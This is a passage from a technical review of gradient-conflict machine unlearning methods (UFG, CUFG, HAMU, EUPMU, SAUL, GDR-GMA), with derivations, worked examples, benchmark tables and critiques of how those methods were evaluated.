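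The idea comes from curriculum learning, in which a model trains on simple examples before difficult ones. A month before Miao and colleagues presented curriculum unlearning as new, *Curriculum Approximate Unlearning for Session-based Recommendation* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a version for recommender systems.

The schedule could help averaging by giving a separate stage to images that the model classifies with high confidence. These images have prediction errors close to zero and therefore tiny gradients, so in an average over the whole forget set, the uncertain images dominate and the confident ones barely affect the angle test. But even in a separate stage, the confident images' average gradient will be short, so the length ratio may fall below $\cos\alpha$, in which case the averaged step still lowers their loss. The schedule also doesn't protect a group once its stage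 is over. Later fine-tuning steps can teach the model those images again, and the program won't detect this unless the current group has the same conflict.

### How well it works

The main baseline in the experiments is SalUn, which trains the model on random labels for the forgotten images but changes only the weights to which the forget loss is most sensitive. The table shows the average gap to the retrained model, where smaller is better.

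| Forgotten data | Network | Fine-tuning | SalUn | UFG | CUFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random 10% | ResNet-18 | 4.90 | 2.47 | 2.38 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10, random 50% | ResNet-18 | 8.95 | 5.44 | 5.25 | 5.11 |
| CIFAR-10, random 50% | VGG-16 | 6.00 | 4.72 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| CIFAR-100, random 10% | ResNet-18 | 14.78 | 8.52 | 7.34 | 6.98 |
| CIFAR-100, random 50% | ResNet-18 | 22.33 | 9.75 | 8.69 | 8.19 |
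| SVHN, random 10% | ResNet-18 | 4.06 | 1.78 | 2.24 | 1.70 |
| SVHN, random 50% | ResNet-18 | 5.92 | 2.84 | 3.05 | 2.70 |
| CIFAR-10, one class | VGG-16 | 11.37 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, one class | ResNet-18 | 27.56 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| SVHN, one class | ResNet-18 | 24.03 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, and VGG-16 is an older type of image classifier. UFG beats plain fine-tuning in every row, usually by a wide margin. Its lead over SalUn is much smaller, and it does worse than SalUn on random SVHN images. CUFG has the smallest gap in every row, though UFG ties it in the last.

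The gains are largest when the forget set is a whole class. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning misclassified 18.9 percent of the forgotten class and UFG misclassified 99.6 percent, while test accuracy stayed within a point of the retrained model's. Averaging suits this task because the retrained model misclassifies every image of the class. Unlearning therefore cannot overshoot the target or destroy legitimate generalization to that class, so extra ascent does harm only if it affects the retained classes. SalUn also comes within a point of the retrained model in these tests, so they do little to distinguish the better methods.

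Random forget sets are a harder test. A model that has merely become worse at everything will also misclassify more of the forgotten images, so it helps to compare its accuracy on those images with its accuracy on test images. A large difference suggests that the model still retains information about the forgotten images. These figures are for ResNet-18 with a random 10 percent of the training images forgotten, and each cell gives the accuracy on forgotten images, the accuracy on test images and the difference.

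| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 92.0 / 91.4 / 0.6 | 77.3 / 74.1 / 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.0 / 92.9 / 5.1 | 97.5 / 75.5 / 22.1 |
| SalUn | 96.0 / 93.1 / 2.9 | 75.6 / 69.1 / 6.5 |
| UFG | 93.2 / 92.0 / 1.3 | 79.3 / 68.7 / 10.7 |

On CIFAR-10, UFG removed most of the accuracy advantage that forgotten images had over test images, so the model did forget and did not just deteriorate. Its retain accuracy was 0.7 points lower than that of fine-tuning. The average gap overstates how well UFG did on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on the forgotten images was only two points from the target, but it came that close partly through general damage, as its test accuracy was almost seven points below that of fine-tuning. It was also still 10.7 points more accurate on forgotten images than on test images.

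UFG's lead over SalUn on CIFAR-100 comes entirely from the membership inference score. SalUn was closer to the retrained model on the other three metrics, but the attack labeled 75 percent of its forgotten images as never seen, compared with 49 percent for the retrained model and 30 percent for UFG. SalUn's score was therefore 26 points too high and UFG's 19 points too low. Whether UFG is better depends on which error matters more. For someone who wants their data erased, UFG's error is probably worse, because it suggests some membership information remains.

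### One seed and an unusual reference

Miao and colleagues fixed the random seed, the number that determines a model's initial weights and the order of its training data, so each result comes from a single run. All the methods start from the same point, but a single run can't show whether a small advantage is luck. When Bai and colleagues ran the same CIFAR-10 task with five seeds, SalUn's average gap had a standard deviation of 0.25 with 10 percent of the data forgotten and 0.76 with half forgotten. UFG's leads over SalUn in those two settings are smaller, at 0.09 and 0.19. Methods that share a seed tend to vary together, which can make small differences between them detectable. Bai and colleagues detected an improvement of 0.11 over SalUn, but they needed five paired runs.

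The starting model may affect the results more than the unlearning run does. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained each classifier with 75 seeds and ran unlearning ten times from each trained model. When they tested the UNSIR method on class removal, differences between the starting models alone gave the accuracy on forgotten images a standard deviation of about six points. For random labeling the variation was almost zero, so the problem depends heavily on the method, and nobody has measured it for UFG. Lanyon and colleagues show that repeating the unlearning from one trained model would not solve the problem, because every repetition is affected by that model's peculiarities.

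This objection does not apply to the improvement over plain fine-tuning, which is 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 with 10 percent of the data forgotten, about ten times the standard deviation that Bai and colleagues found for fine-tuning. The improvement may still depend on the learning rate, which Miao and colleagues set to 0.01 for all methods based on fine-tuning. In *Challenging Forgets*, plain fine-tuning came close to the target forget-set error on this task.

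The retrained model is a more serious problem for the comparison with SalUn. Miao and colleagues' retrained ResNet-18 reached a test accuracy of 91.4 percent on CIFAR-10 with 10 percent of the training data forgotten. *SalUn* (2023), the paper that introduced the rival method, reports 94.3 percent, as do Bai and colleagues. Miao and colleagues write that they used the same settings as *SalUn*, but their other results suggest that something went wrong with the retrained ResNet-18. Gradient ascent, which hardly changed the original model, had a test accuracy of 93.7 percent, and losing a tenth of the training data should not lower accuracy by more than two points. Their retrained VGG-16 reached 94.4 percent on the same task.

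Scoring against a weak reference favors methods that lower test accuracy. When the same unlearned models are scored against the retrained model from the *SalUn* paper, SalUn has the smallest average gap at 1.0, compared with 1.9 for both UFG and CUFG and 3.2 for fine-tuning. This check is rough because the two references come from different training runs and the membership attacks may also differ. Still, it shows that the ranking of SalUn and UFG in the main experiment depends on the reference, while UFG beats fine-tuning with either one.

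The VGG-16 test with half of CIFAR-10 forgotten is probably more reliable, because its retrained model's test accuracy, 91.6 percent, is close to the 91.7 percent that *SalUn* gives for ResNet-18. UFG led SalUn by 0.33 in this test, again in a single run. CUFG also beat SalUn in all ten rows of the results table, which would be unlikely if the methods were equally good and each row were an independent, fair test. But the authors tuned $\gamma$ for their own method, and the ten rows include the two settings with inflated leads.

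The evidence for the curriculum is the difference between UFG and CUFG, which ranges from zero to 0.54. The largest improvement, on SVHN with 10 percent forgotten, came mainly from higher retain and test accuracy. Splitting the forget set changes the forget gradient even if the groups are random, and Miao and colleagues did not test random groups or the reverse order. *CUNO* (2026) includes the reverse order, a simple check, for graph neural networks.

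### The comparisons nobody has run

None of these experiments compares averaging with projection. Miao and colleagues cite projected gradients and orthogonal decomposition as inspiration, but include neither among their baselines. In the worked example, projecting the retain gradient lowers the retain loss by $16\eta$ and averaging lowers it by only $6.5\eta$, but only averaging makes the model forget. Two-sided projection is therefore the fairer comparison. In the example it beats averaging on both losses, raising the forget loss by $10.24\eta$ and lowering the retain loss by $16\eta$, though largely because its step is longer. When the gradients have equal length, averaging and two-sided projection differ only in step size, so any other difference must come from unequal lengths or from the threshold.

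They also did not test whether the angle matters. The natural control would average the two updates on every step, whatever the angle. This is close to an older method, NegGrad+, which always combines fine-tuning on retained data with gradient ascent on the forget set. If NegGrad+ with a tuned weight did as well as UFG, the threshold would be unnecessary.

*Machine Unlearning via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting and Multi-stage Objective Optimization* gives some idea of how the constant mixture behaves. When a random 10 percent of Tiny ImageNet was forgotten, NegGrad+ reduced a ResNet-18's average gap from the retrained model to 18.5 points, compared with 25.7 for fine-tuning. On a vision transformer, it increased the gap from 1.8 to 2.7. A threshold might have prevented that increase by leaving most of the transformer's steps unchanged, but only if the measured angles were large in the transformer,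 which needed no correction, and small in the ResNet-18, which did. Neither paper reports these angles.

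## Setting the threshold from a required amount of forgetting or a tolerated loss

UFG sets its angle threshold by grid search, so an angle that works for one model and batch size may not suit another. A user can instead derive the angle from a requirement, such as a minimum amount of forgetting per step in HAMU-Q, from Chen and colleagues, or the largest acceptable increase in the retain loss in EUPMU, from Zhou and colleagues.

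### Requiring a minimum amount of forgetting

HAMU stands for hardness-aware multi-objective unlearning, where "hardness" is the dot product of the two gradients. At each step, HAMU-Q solves for the change in the weights, $\Delta$, that lowers the retain loss the most while raising the forget loss by at least $Q$:

$$\min_\Delta\; g_r \cdot \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_f \cdot \Delta \ge Q, \quad \|\Delta\| \le R$$

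The limit $R$ keeps the step short enough for the first-order approximation to hold. Chen and colleagues set it to $\eta\|g_r\|$, the length of an ordinary fine-tuning step.

Without the forgetting requirement, the best step of this length would be the fine-tuning step itself. It changes the forget loss by $-R\|g_f\|\cos\alpha$. The largest rise that any permitted step can produce is $R\|g_f\|$, by pure ascent, so it helps to write the requirement as a share of this maximum:

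$$\sin\varphi = \frac{Q}{R\,\|g_f\|}$$

The plain step forgets enough if $-\cos\alpha \ge \sin\varphi$, which means that the conflict angle is at least $90° + \varphi$.

At smaller angles the program has to mix in some ascent, but no more than necessary. The requirement fixes the part of the step along $g_f$ at $Q/\|g_f\| = R\sin\varphi$. By the Pythagorean theorem, this leaves a length of $R\cos\varphi$ for movement that doesn't affect the forget loss. The best use of it is to move against $g_\perp$, the part of the retain gradient perpendicular to $g_f$:

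$$\Delta = R\sin\varphi\,\frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|} \;-\; R\cos\varphi\,\frac{g_\perp}{\|g_\perp\|}$$

The retain gradient has a component of $\|g_r\|\cos\alpha$ along $g_f$ and one of $\|g_r\|\sin\alpha$ along $g_\perp$. The retain loss therefore changes by

$$\Delta L_r \approx R\,\|g_r\|\,(\sin\varphi\cos\alpha - \cos\varphi\sin\alpha) = -R\,\|g_r\|\sin(\alpha - \varphi)$$

This formula also shows when to stop. If $\alpha$ is below $\varphi$, the sine is negative, so to first order every step of length $R$ that produces the required forgetting $Q$ also raises the retain loss.

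```
R = learning_rate * length(g_r)
s = Q / (R * length(g_f))
if s > 1: stop                  # no permitted step forgets enough
phi = arcsin(s)
if alpha < phi: stop            # forgetting by Q would harm retained data
if alpha >= 90 + phi:
    step = -learning_rate * g_r
else:
    step = R*sin(phi)*unit(g_f) - R*cos(phi)*unit(g_perp)
weights = weights + step
```

Chen and colleagues state both limits as dot products. The plain step suffices when the dot product is at most $-Q\|g_r\|/R$, and the run stops when it exceeds $\sqrt{\|g_r\|^2\|g_f\|^2 - Q^2\|g_r\|^2/R^2}$. Dividing these limits by $\|g_r\|\|g_f\|$ gives $-\sin\varphi$ and $\cos\varphi$, the cosines of the two angles above.

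### The thresholds in the worked example

In their experiments, Chen and colleagues clip each gradient to a length of at most 1 and usually set $Q$ to half the learning rate. If both gradients have length 1, $\sin\varphi$ is 0.5 and $\varphi$ is 30 degrees. Plain fine-tuning is then enough when the angle between the gradients is at least 120 degrees, and no step serves both goals when it is below 30 degrees.

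Clipping turns the gradients of the worked example into $g_f = (1, 0)$ and $g_r = (0.6, 0.8)$, still 53.1 degrees apart. This angle is between the limits, so the program takes the mixed step $\eta\,(0.5, -0.87)$. The forget loss rises by the required $0.5\eta$, and the retain loss falls by about $0.39\eta$. Plain fine-tuning would have lowered the forget loss by $0.6\eta$ and the retain loss by $\eta$.

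The next table varies $Q$ for the same two gradients. The last column gives the changes in the forget loss and the retain loss, in that order, in units of $\eta$.

| $Q/\eta$ | Plain step suffices from | No step serves both goals below | Changes at 53.1° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0° | 0 / −0.80 |
| 0.1 | 95.7° | 5.7° | +0.10 / −0.74 |
| 0.3 | 107.5° | 17.5° | +0.30 / −0.58 |
| 0.5 | 120° | 30° | +0.50 / −0.39 |
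| 0.8 | 143.1° | 53.1° | +0.80 / 0 |
| 0.9 | 154.2° | 64.2° | +0.90 / +0.19 |

With $Q = 0$, HAMU-Q is the same as projecting the retain gradient and restoring its length. As $Q$ grows, the step turns toward ascent. At $Q = 0.5\eta$, the step is $-\eta\,(1.08\,g_r + 1.15\,u)$, close to an equal mixture of the two updates. In the last row, the program would stop because the required forgetting would raise the retain loss.

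HAMU-Q also corrects steps that don't conflict with forgetting. At 100 degrees, a plain step raises the forget loss by $0.17\eta$, which helps forgetting but is less than the required $0.5\eta$. UFG leaves such steps alone because its threshold never exceeds 90 degrees. HAMU-Q also has no jump at its threshold, since the mixed step equals the plain one at $90° + \varphi$.

With clipping, $Q$ is better understood as a share of the steepest possible rise than as an amount of loss. The original gradients in the example have lengths 4 and 5, so the same step actually raises the forget loss by $2\eta$ and lowers the retain loss by $1.96\eta$.

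The limits also change when the gradients become shorter than 1. If $Q$ stays at $0.5\eta$ and the retain gradient shrinks to 0.6, $\varphi$ rises to 56 degrees and the run in the worked example stops. If the retain gradient shrinks below 0.5, no permitted step forgets enough at any angle, because $R$ depends on that gradient. A model that fits the retained data very well has a short retain gradient, so the program can stop because the permitted step is too short, even though the two sets barely conflict.

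A variant called HAMU-U instead raises the forget loss as much as possible while requiring the retain loss to fall by at least $U$. Here $R$ is the length of an ascent step. The angle rules stay the same, except that $\sin\varphi = U/(R\|g_r\|)$ and the plain step is ascent. In the worked example with $U = 0.5\eta$, the forget loss rises by $0.39\eta$ and the retain loss falls by $0.5\eta$.

### When no step serves both goals

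The stopping rule depends on $Q$, the amount of forgetting the user requires. If $Q$ is small enough, some step serves both goals unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction. A program could therefore lower $Q$ and forget more slowly instead of stopping.

*GRIN+* (2026), a method for medical data, sets a minimum rise in the forget loss and a maximum rise in the retain loss, then seeks the shortest step that meets both. Without a limit on length, such a step exists to first order whenever the angle between the two gradients is above zero. Conflict makes the step longer, however, and the first-order calculation is less reliable for longer steps. Suppose the gradients have length 1, the forget loss must rise by $0.5\eta$ and the retain loss must not rise. The shortest step then has length $0.63\eta$ at 53.1 degrees and $2.9\eta$ at 10 degrees.

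A method that compares the gradients weight by weight can stop even when a step that serves both goals still exists. Dine, Furon and Faure (2025), in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*, call an update feasible if, to first order, it harms neither goal. Their method builds such updates by changing only the weights for which the unlearning gradient and the retain gradient have the same sign. In the worked example, $u = (-4, 0)$ and $g_r = (3, 4)$ have the same sign in neither entry, so the method changes nothing, yet HAMU-Q's mixed step serves both goals. Dine and colleagues prove that the signs agree nowhere at a constrained optimum, but this example shows that they can also agree nowhere at a point that is not an optimum.

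Noise affects both tests. Dine and colleagues used one batch to estimate how likely the true gradients were to agree in sign at each weight. The signs probably agreed for about a quarter of the weights and probably disagreed for another quarter. For the remaining half, the batch gave almost no information. Their method therefore favors weights for which agreement is likely.

For HAMU-Q, noise pushes the measured angle toward 90 degrees. If only the retain gradient is noisy, and its noise is more than 0.58 times as long as the true gradient, even perfectly aligned gradients will typically appear more than 30 degrees apart, so the rule will rarely fire. Chen and colleagues worry about the opposite error, in which a fluctuation ends the run too soon. They suggest averaging the ratio of the dot product to its limit over several steps, or stopping only after repeated violations. Neither remedy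 removes the bias toward 90 degrees. Removing it requires larger batches or averaged gradients.

### How HAMU performed on images

Chen and colleagues tested HAMU with a small ResNet-20 on the same CIFAR-10 forget sets they had used to link similarity to conflict. To make these sets, they replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the original class with images from the whole dataset. At 100 percent, the forget set is a random sample.

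When the model had to forget a whole class, both HAMU variants and a plain sum of ascent and fine-tuning raised the forget loss and lowered the retain loss over five epochs. With 75 percent of the images replaced, the plain sum hardly changed either loss, and pure ascent raised both. Only the HAMU variants made noticeable progress on one goal without harming the other.

With all images replaced, HAMU-Q raised the retain loss too, and HAMU-U failed to forget. Chen and colleagues had switched off the stopping rule for this comparison to show what happens in the hardest cases, and they also left it off in some of their other experiments. These results therefore describe the update rules without the stopping rule. With the full algorithm, some of the runs might have ended earlier.

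The required forgetting is also questionable for a random forget set, which is the hardest case. The forget loss should rise only to the level of the test loss, but HAMU-Q has no such endpoint and requires another $Q$ at every step.

A higher $Q$ reached a forget loss of 1.0 in fewer epochs but left the model worse on retained data. This follows from the angle formula. In the worked example, a $Q$ of $0.1\eta$ gives 7.4 units of retain progress for each unit of forgetting, while $0.5\eta$ gives 0.8, but the smaller $Q$ takes five times as many steps to forget the same amount. Chen and colleagues leave the choice to the user, who can pick a small $Q$ if computing time is plentiful.

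The number of steps matters as much as $Q$. In a test of batch sizes from 2,048 down to 128 images, each halving doubled the number of steps per epoch and multiplied the rise in the forget loss by about 2.3 to 2.4. With batches of 2,048, the forget loss rose by 0.48 and accuracy on the forgotten images was still 58.8 percent. With batches of 128, the loss rose by 14.7 and that accuracy fell to zero, while retain accuracy dropped from 86.2 to 72.7 percent. Batches of 512 gave a better balance, with accuracy of 18.1 percent on forgotten images and 88.8 percent on retained ones. Because the number of steps changed along with the noise, the test can't isolate the effect of either.

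HAMU-Q should raise the forget loss by at least $Q$ times the number of steps, as long as the approximation holds. With batches of 2,048, even 25 epochs would be only about 550 steps, which guarantee a rise of 0.03 at a $Q$ of 0.00005. The actual rise was much larger, at 0.48, probably because the gradients were much longer before clipping. Because the guarantee is so loose, a user who needs a specific forget loss still has to measure it during the run.

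### Conflict grows as unlearning proceeds

With half of the forget set replaced, Chen and colleagues continued unlearning for 25 epochs, using the stopping rule only to mark where it would have ended the run. The dot product of the gradients grew, and HAMU-Q's progress on retained data slowed and then reversed. They suggest that the run uses up the directions that serve both forgetting and retention.

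The rule triggered at about the right time, though slightly after retained performance began to fall. Chen and colleagues attribute the delay to errors in the linear approximation and recommend stopping a little before the limit. In this run, they applied the requirement to each layer separately and compared the sum of the layers' limits with $Q$, so that layers with little conflict could compensate for the others.

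This is the best evidence for the rule, but it comes from a single mixture of images in a small network. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the 25 epochs on two processors took about as much compute as training the original model for 50 epochs on one. If unlearning takes that much compute, retraining would be the better choice.

### The test on Llama-2-7B

The language-model test used a version of TOFU with 400 questions to forget and 3,600 to keep. A harder version added paraphrases of the forgotten questions to the retained data. As expected, the average dot product was higher in the harder version (0.00061) than in the easier one (0.00040). If these gradients had length 1, however, both values would mean that the gradients were almost exactly perpendicular. The values may instead be averages over layers, which have shorter gradients.

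In both versions, only HAMU-Q and the plain sum improved both losses, and HAMU-Q improved them more. HAMU-Q stopped when no permitted step could raise the forget loss by $Q$, a weaker condition than the angle rule, which did not end these runs. Chen and colleagues also ended runs when the forget loss fell below 0.1 or the retain loss rose above 0.4. Both losses started at about 0.3.

HAMU-U raised the retain loss slightly, although its constraint requires the loss to fall. The constraint applies to a linear approximation of the loss, while the actual loss also depends on curvature. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate and kept $U$ at $0.6\eta$, the retain loss fell. This makes sense because halving the learning rate halves the required decrease but cuts the curvature term to a quarter.

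A further comparison used a momentum-based optimizer for three epochs. A membership score of 0.5 means that an attacker can only guess.

| Method | Change in retain loss | Change in forget loss | Accuracy on retained and forgotten text | Usefulness | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 92.4% and 90.7% | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Plain sum | +1.45 | +11.28 | 76.9% and 48.5% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
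| GRU | +105.21 | +105.33 | 0.2% and 0.2% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| PCGrad | +1.44 | +11.33 | 76.9% and 48.5% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| HAMU-Q | −0.15 | +2.08 | 97.6% and 75.4% | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| HAMU-U | −0.01 | +4.37 | 93.1% and 66.3% | 0.79 | 0.20 |

HAMU-Q has by far the best usefulness and a membership score close to the target, but it also forgot the least of the methods in the table. The plain sum clearly went too far, and it might do much better with fewer steps or less weight on ascent. Chen and colleagues gave every method the same learning rate and number of steps, so they did not compare the methods at equal forgetting.

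The results for the two projection methods are suspicious. GRU did almost exactly as much damage as pure ascent, which raised the losses by 105.39 and 105.55, and PCGrad almost exactly matched the plain sum. PCGrad's match may not indicate a problem, because two-sided projection points in the same direction as the plain sum when the gradients are equally long. GRU's result is harder to explain, because GRU is designed to keep the retain loss from rising. Chen and colleagues write that both methods project when $g_f$ and $g_r$ form an obtuse angle, but their $g_f$ is the gradient of the ordinary loss, so forgetting conflicts with retention when the angle is acute. Implemented as described, both methods would correct only the harmless steps. Elsewhere the paper mentions a negated forget gradient for PCGrad, so the mistake may be only in the description. Until someone checks the code, the table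 is weak evidence that HAMU-Q beats projection.

### Tolerating a limited loss

EUPMU (efficient utility-preserving machine unlearning) begins with the unlearning direction $u$ and changes it only if the step would do too much harm. The user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and the retain loss may rise by at most $\eta\varepsilon$ per step:

$$\max_v\; u \cdot v - \tfrac12\|v\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_r \cdot v \ge -\varepsilon$$

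The quadratic term keeps the step from growing without limit. If $u$ already meets the constraint, it is the solution. Otherwise the program adds just enough of the retain gradient:

$$v = u + \lambda g_r, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{-g_r \cdot u - \varepsilon}{\|g_r\|^2}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, this is GRU's update. In the worked example with the original gradients, $-g_r \cdot u = 12$ and $\|g_r\|^2 = 25$. A tolerance of 5 gives a weight of $7/25 = 0.28$ and the vector $(-3.16, 1.12)$. The forget loss rises by $12.64\eta$, compared with $10.24\eta$ for GRU, and the retain loss rises by the tolerated $5\eta$. A tolerance of 12 or more leaves the ascent step unchanged.

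For gradient ascent, the tolerance also defines an angle threshold:

$$\cos\gamma = \frac{\varepsilon}{\|g_r\|\,\|g_f\|}$$

In the example, the cosine is $5/20$ and the threshold is 75.5 degrees. If both gradients doubled in length, the threshold would rise to 86.4 degrees, because an update at the same angle would do four times as much harm. The correction starts from zero at the threshold, so the update doesn't jump when the angle crosses it.

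The tolerance matters most when the gradients point the same way. Suppose $g_f$ is $(4, 0)$ and $g_r$ is $(5, 0)$. GRU's update is then zero, and HAMU-Q would stop the run so that the user can reconsider. With a tolerance of 5, EUPMU uses the vector $(-1, 0)$, which raises the forget loss by $4\eta$ and the retain loss by $5\eta$. EUPMU continues as long as each step stays within its limit.

These limits add up over a run, so the retain loss can rise by about the sum of $\eta\varepsilon$ over all steps, ignoring curvature. A user who accepts a total rise of 0.1 over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 should choose $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The example's tolerance of 5 would permit a total rise of 50 over the same run.

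This makes $\varepsilon$ easier to interpret than UFG's tuned angle. But Zhou and colleagues still chose $\varepsilon$ for image classifiers by searching values from 0.001 to 0.5, and they list the lack of a rule for setting it as a limitation.

### Replacing the second gradient with a loss measurement

The exact formula needs two gradients at every step, which nearly doubles the computation. EUPMU avoids this by adjusting $\lambda$ gradually. After each step, the program measures the retain loss again on the same batch and updates the weight:

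$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \beta\left(\frac{L_r^{\text{after}} - L_r^{\text{before}}}{\eta} - \varepsilon\right)$$

The weight on retention, $\lambda$, increases if the retain loss rose by more than $\eta\varepsilon$ and decreases otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly $\lambda$ changes, and the program keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a chosen maximum. The program then adds $\lambda$ times the retain loss to the unlearning loss and computes the gradient of the sum in one backward pass.

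Suppose the worked example's gradients stayed constant, with $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\beta = 0.01$. The first step would be pure ascent and raise the retain loss by $12\eta$, which exceeds the limit by $7\eta$, so the weight would increase from 0 to 0.07. The second update would bring it to 0.12, and after ten updates it would be 0.26, close to the exact 0.28. With $\beta$ above 0.08, the weight would overshoot 0.28 by more at each update until it hit its bounds.

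The approximation is a weighted sum whose weight changes with the retain loss. It doesn't measure an angle, and it responds only after a harmful step.

A faster version, EUPMU-fast, skips the extra measurement and compares the losses of consecutive retained batches. The difference includes random variation between batches, which is magnified when it is divided by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00006, which Zhou and colleagues used for the exact method, a difference of 0.001 would become about 17, far above 0.5, the largest tolerance they tried for image classifiers. The printed formula for this version also has the wrong sign, so it would lower the weight on retention whenever the retain loss rose.

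### How EUPMU performed on images

Zhou and colleagues tested random forgetting with a ResNet-18 and averaged ten trials for each setting. The table gives the average gap to the retrained model.

| Forgotten data | Fine-tuning | SalUn | EUPMU | EUPMU-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 2.92 | 3.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 4.88 | 5.26 | 1.88 | 1.56 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 13.31 | 9.00 | 4.66 | 8.11 |
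| CIFAR-100, 50% | 14.03 | 6.23 | 4.78 | 13.54 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10% | 20.16 | 4.07 | 3.85 | 6.83 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 50% | 24.68 | 8.57 | 8.55 | 14.71 |

One of the two versions had the smallest gap in all of these settings, and also when 30 percent of each dataset was forgotten. The lead over SalUn on Tiny ImageNet is very small when 10 or 50 percent of the data was forgotten, and Zhou and colleagues give no error bars. EUPMU-fast did much worse than EUPMU on the two larger sets of classes, as expected from its noisy measurements.

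With 10 percent of CIFAR-10 forgotten, EUPMU's whole advantage over SalUn came from the membership score. EUPMU came within 0.01 points of the retrained model's score, while SalUn missed it by 14.5. SalUn was closer to the retrained model on the other three metrics, with a mean difference of 0.36 points compared with 1.15 for EUPMU. With 10 percent of CIFAR-100 forgotten, EUPMU misclassified 9.7 percent of the forgotten images, while the retrained model misclassified 23.1 percent, so a method that limits harm to retained data can still forget too little.

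The benefit is clearer when half of CIFAR-100 is forgotten. EUPMU kept a test accuracy of 64.1 percent, compared with 52.9 percent for SalUn and 67.8 percent for the retrained model, although it still forgot less than SalUn.

An ablation on removing one class from CIFAR-10 compares the corrections more directly. All four methods used random labels as the unlearning loss.

| Method | Forget-set error | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Time per epoch, relative to the weighted sum |
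|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 100% | 100% | 94.7% | |
| Weighted sum | 98.4% | 96.9% | 91.0% | 1.00 |
| PCGrad | 98.7% | 98.6% | 92.7% | 1.76 |
| Exact correction with a tolerance | 99.5% | 99.3% | 93.7% | 1.76 |
| EUPMU | 99.6% | 99.7% | 94.3% | 1.17 |

EUPMU performed slightly better than the exact correction it approximates and ran much faster. Zhou and colleagues argue that a slowly changing weight is more stable than one computed from noisy gradients. This is plausible, but they tuned two settings for EUPMU and only the tolerance for the exact version, whose learning rate they fixed, so the difference in performance may come from tuning.

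They also removed concepts from image generators. After they removed each of ten object classes from Stable Diffusion in turn, a classifier recognized the class in none of EUPMU's images and in 0.18 percent of SalUn's. The average FID, which measures damage to other images (lower is better), was 1.03 for EUPMU and 1.22 for SalUn. On about 4,700 prompts, a detector found nudity 608 times in the original generator's images, compared with 13 times after SalUn and 6 times after EUPMU.

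It is unclear how much the tolerance contributed to the results with Stable Diffusion, for which $\varepsilon$ was 1,000. Zhou and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.00001, but also a value of 0.01 for the symbol that denotes the step size in their formula. With the larger value, $\lambda$ would be nonzero only if the retain loss rose by more than 10 in a single step. Unless the loss has a very large scale, this would practically never happen, and the method would use only the unlearning loss.

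### Setting a target for the whole run

HAMU-Q and EUPMU limit each step, but users usually care about the final model. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, instead minimize the retain loss on the condition that the forget loss reaches a fixed level $c$. The weight on forgetting follows the remaining shortfall:

$$\lambda_f \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_f + \mu\,(c - L_f)\bigr)$$

Here $\mu$ sets how fast the weight adjusts. The weight grows while the forget loss is below $c$ and shrinks once the loss is above it. When the weight reaches zero, the program switches off the forgetting update and only fine-tunes. If fine-tuning then brings the forget loss back below $c$, the weight rises again. The method therefore responds to relearning without measuring the angle that causes it.

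Choi and colleagues tested this controller on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Adding it to a baseline that kept separate optimizer states for the two goals improved general usefulness whether the model had to forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the data.

Cheng and colleagues use a similar adaptive weight for the opposite constraint. Their first stage raises the forget loss as far as it can while limiting damage to retained data that is not closely related to the forget set. They leave the closely related examples to a second stage, so the first stage does not have to protect the examples that conflict most with forgetting.

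For privacy, a target for the forget loss fits the goal better than a minimum rise per step. When the forget set is a random sample, a natural choice for $c$ is the loss on test images, which can be measured without the retrained model. This choice doesn't work when the forget set is a whole class, because the retrained model does far worse on that class. The constraint also only keeps the forget loss from falling too low, so if the loss overshoots $c$, it comes back down only if fine-tuning on the retained data happens to lower it.

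## Applying the correction with real optimizers and large models

The formulas so far assume that each step subtracts the learning rate times the corrected vector. Most engineers train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately and mixes in earlier gradients. Either operation can undo a correction. Even without Adam, correcting the direction may not be enough if one of the two updates is much longer than the other.

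### Balancing the two updates

In the fixed-weight tests in *GDR-GMA*, raising the weight on ascent from 0.3 to 0.4 was enough to switch the dominant gradient from retain to forget. A likely reason is that the gradient of a confidently classified image starts out tiny but grows as ascent makes the prediction worse, so the forget gradient gets stronger even when its weight is fixed.

*GDR-GMA* therefore replaces the fixed weight with one that depends on how far the retain loss has moved:

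$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(s\,(|L_r - L_r^0| - \epsilon)\bigr)}$$

Here $L_r$ is the loss on the current retained batch, and $L_r^0$ is the original model's loss on the whole retain set. The program multiplies the ascent update by $\lambda$ and the retain update by $1-\lambda$. The tolerance $\epsilon$, set to 0.02, is the change in loss at which both updates get equal weight. The steepness $s$, set to 100, controls how abruptly $\lambda$ changes. The paper calls the steepness $\gamma$, but it is unrelated to the angle threshold. $\lambda$ is 0.88 when the retain loss has not changed, 0.73 after a change of 0.01 and 0.05 after a change of 0.05. In tests, the steepness affected the run time but not the average gap, while a higher tolerance shortened the run and widened the gap.

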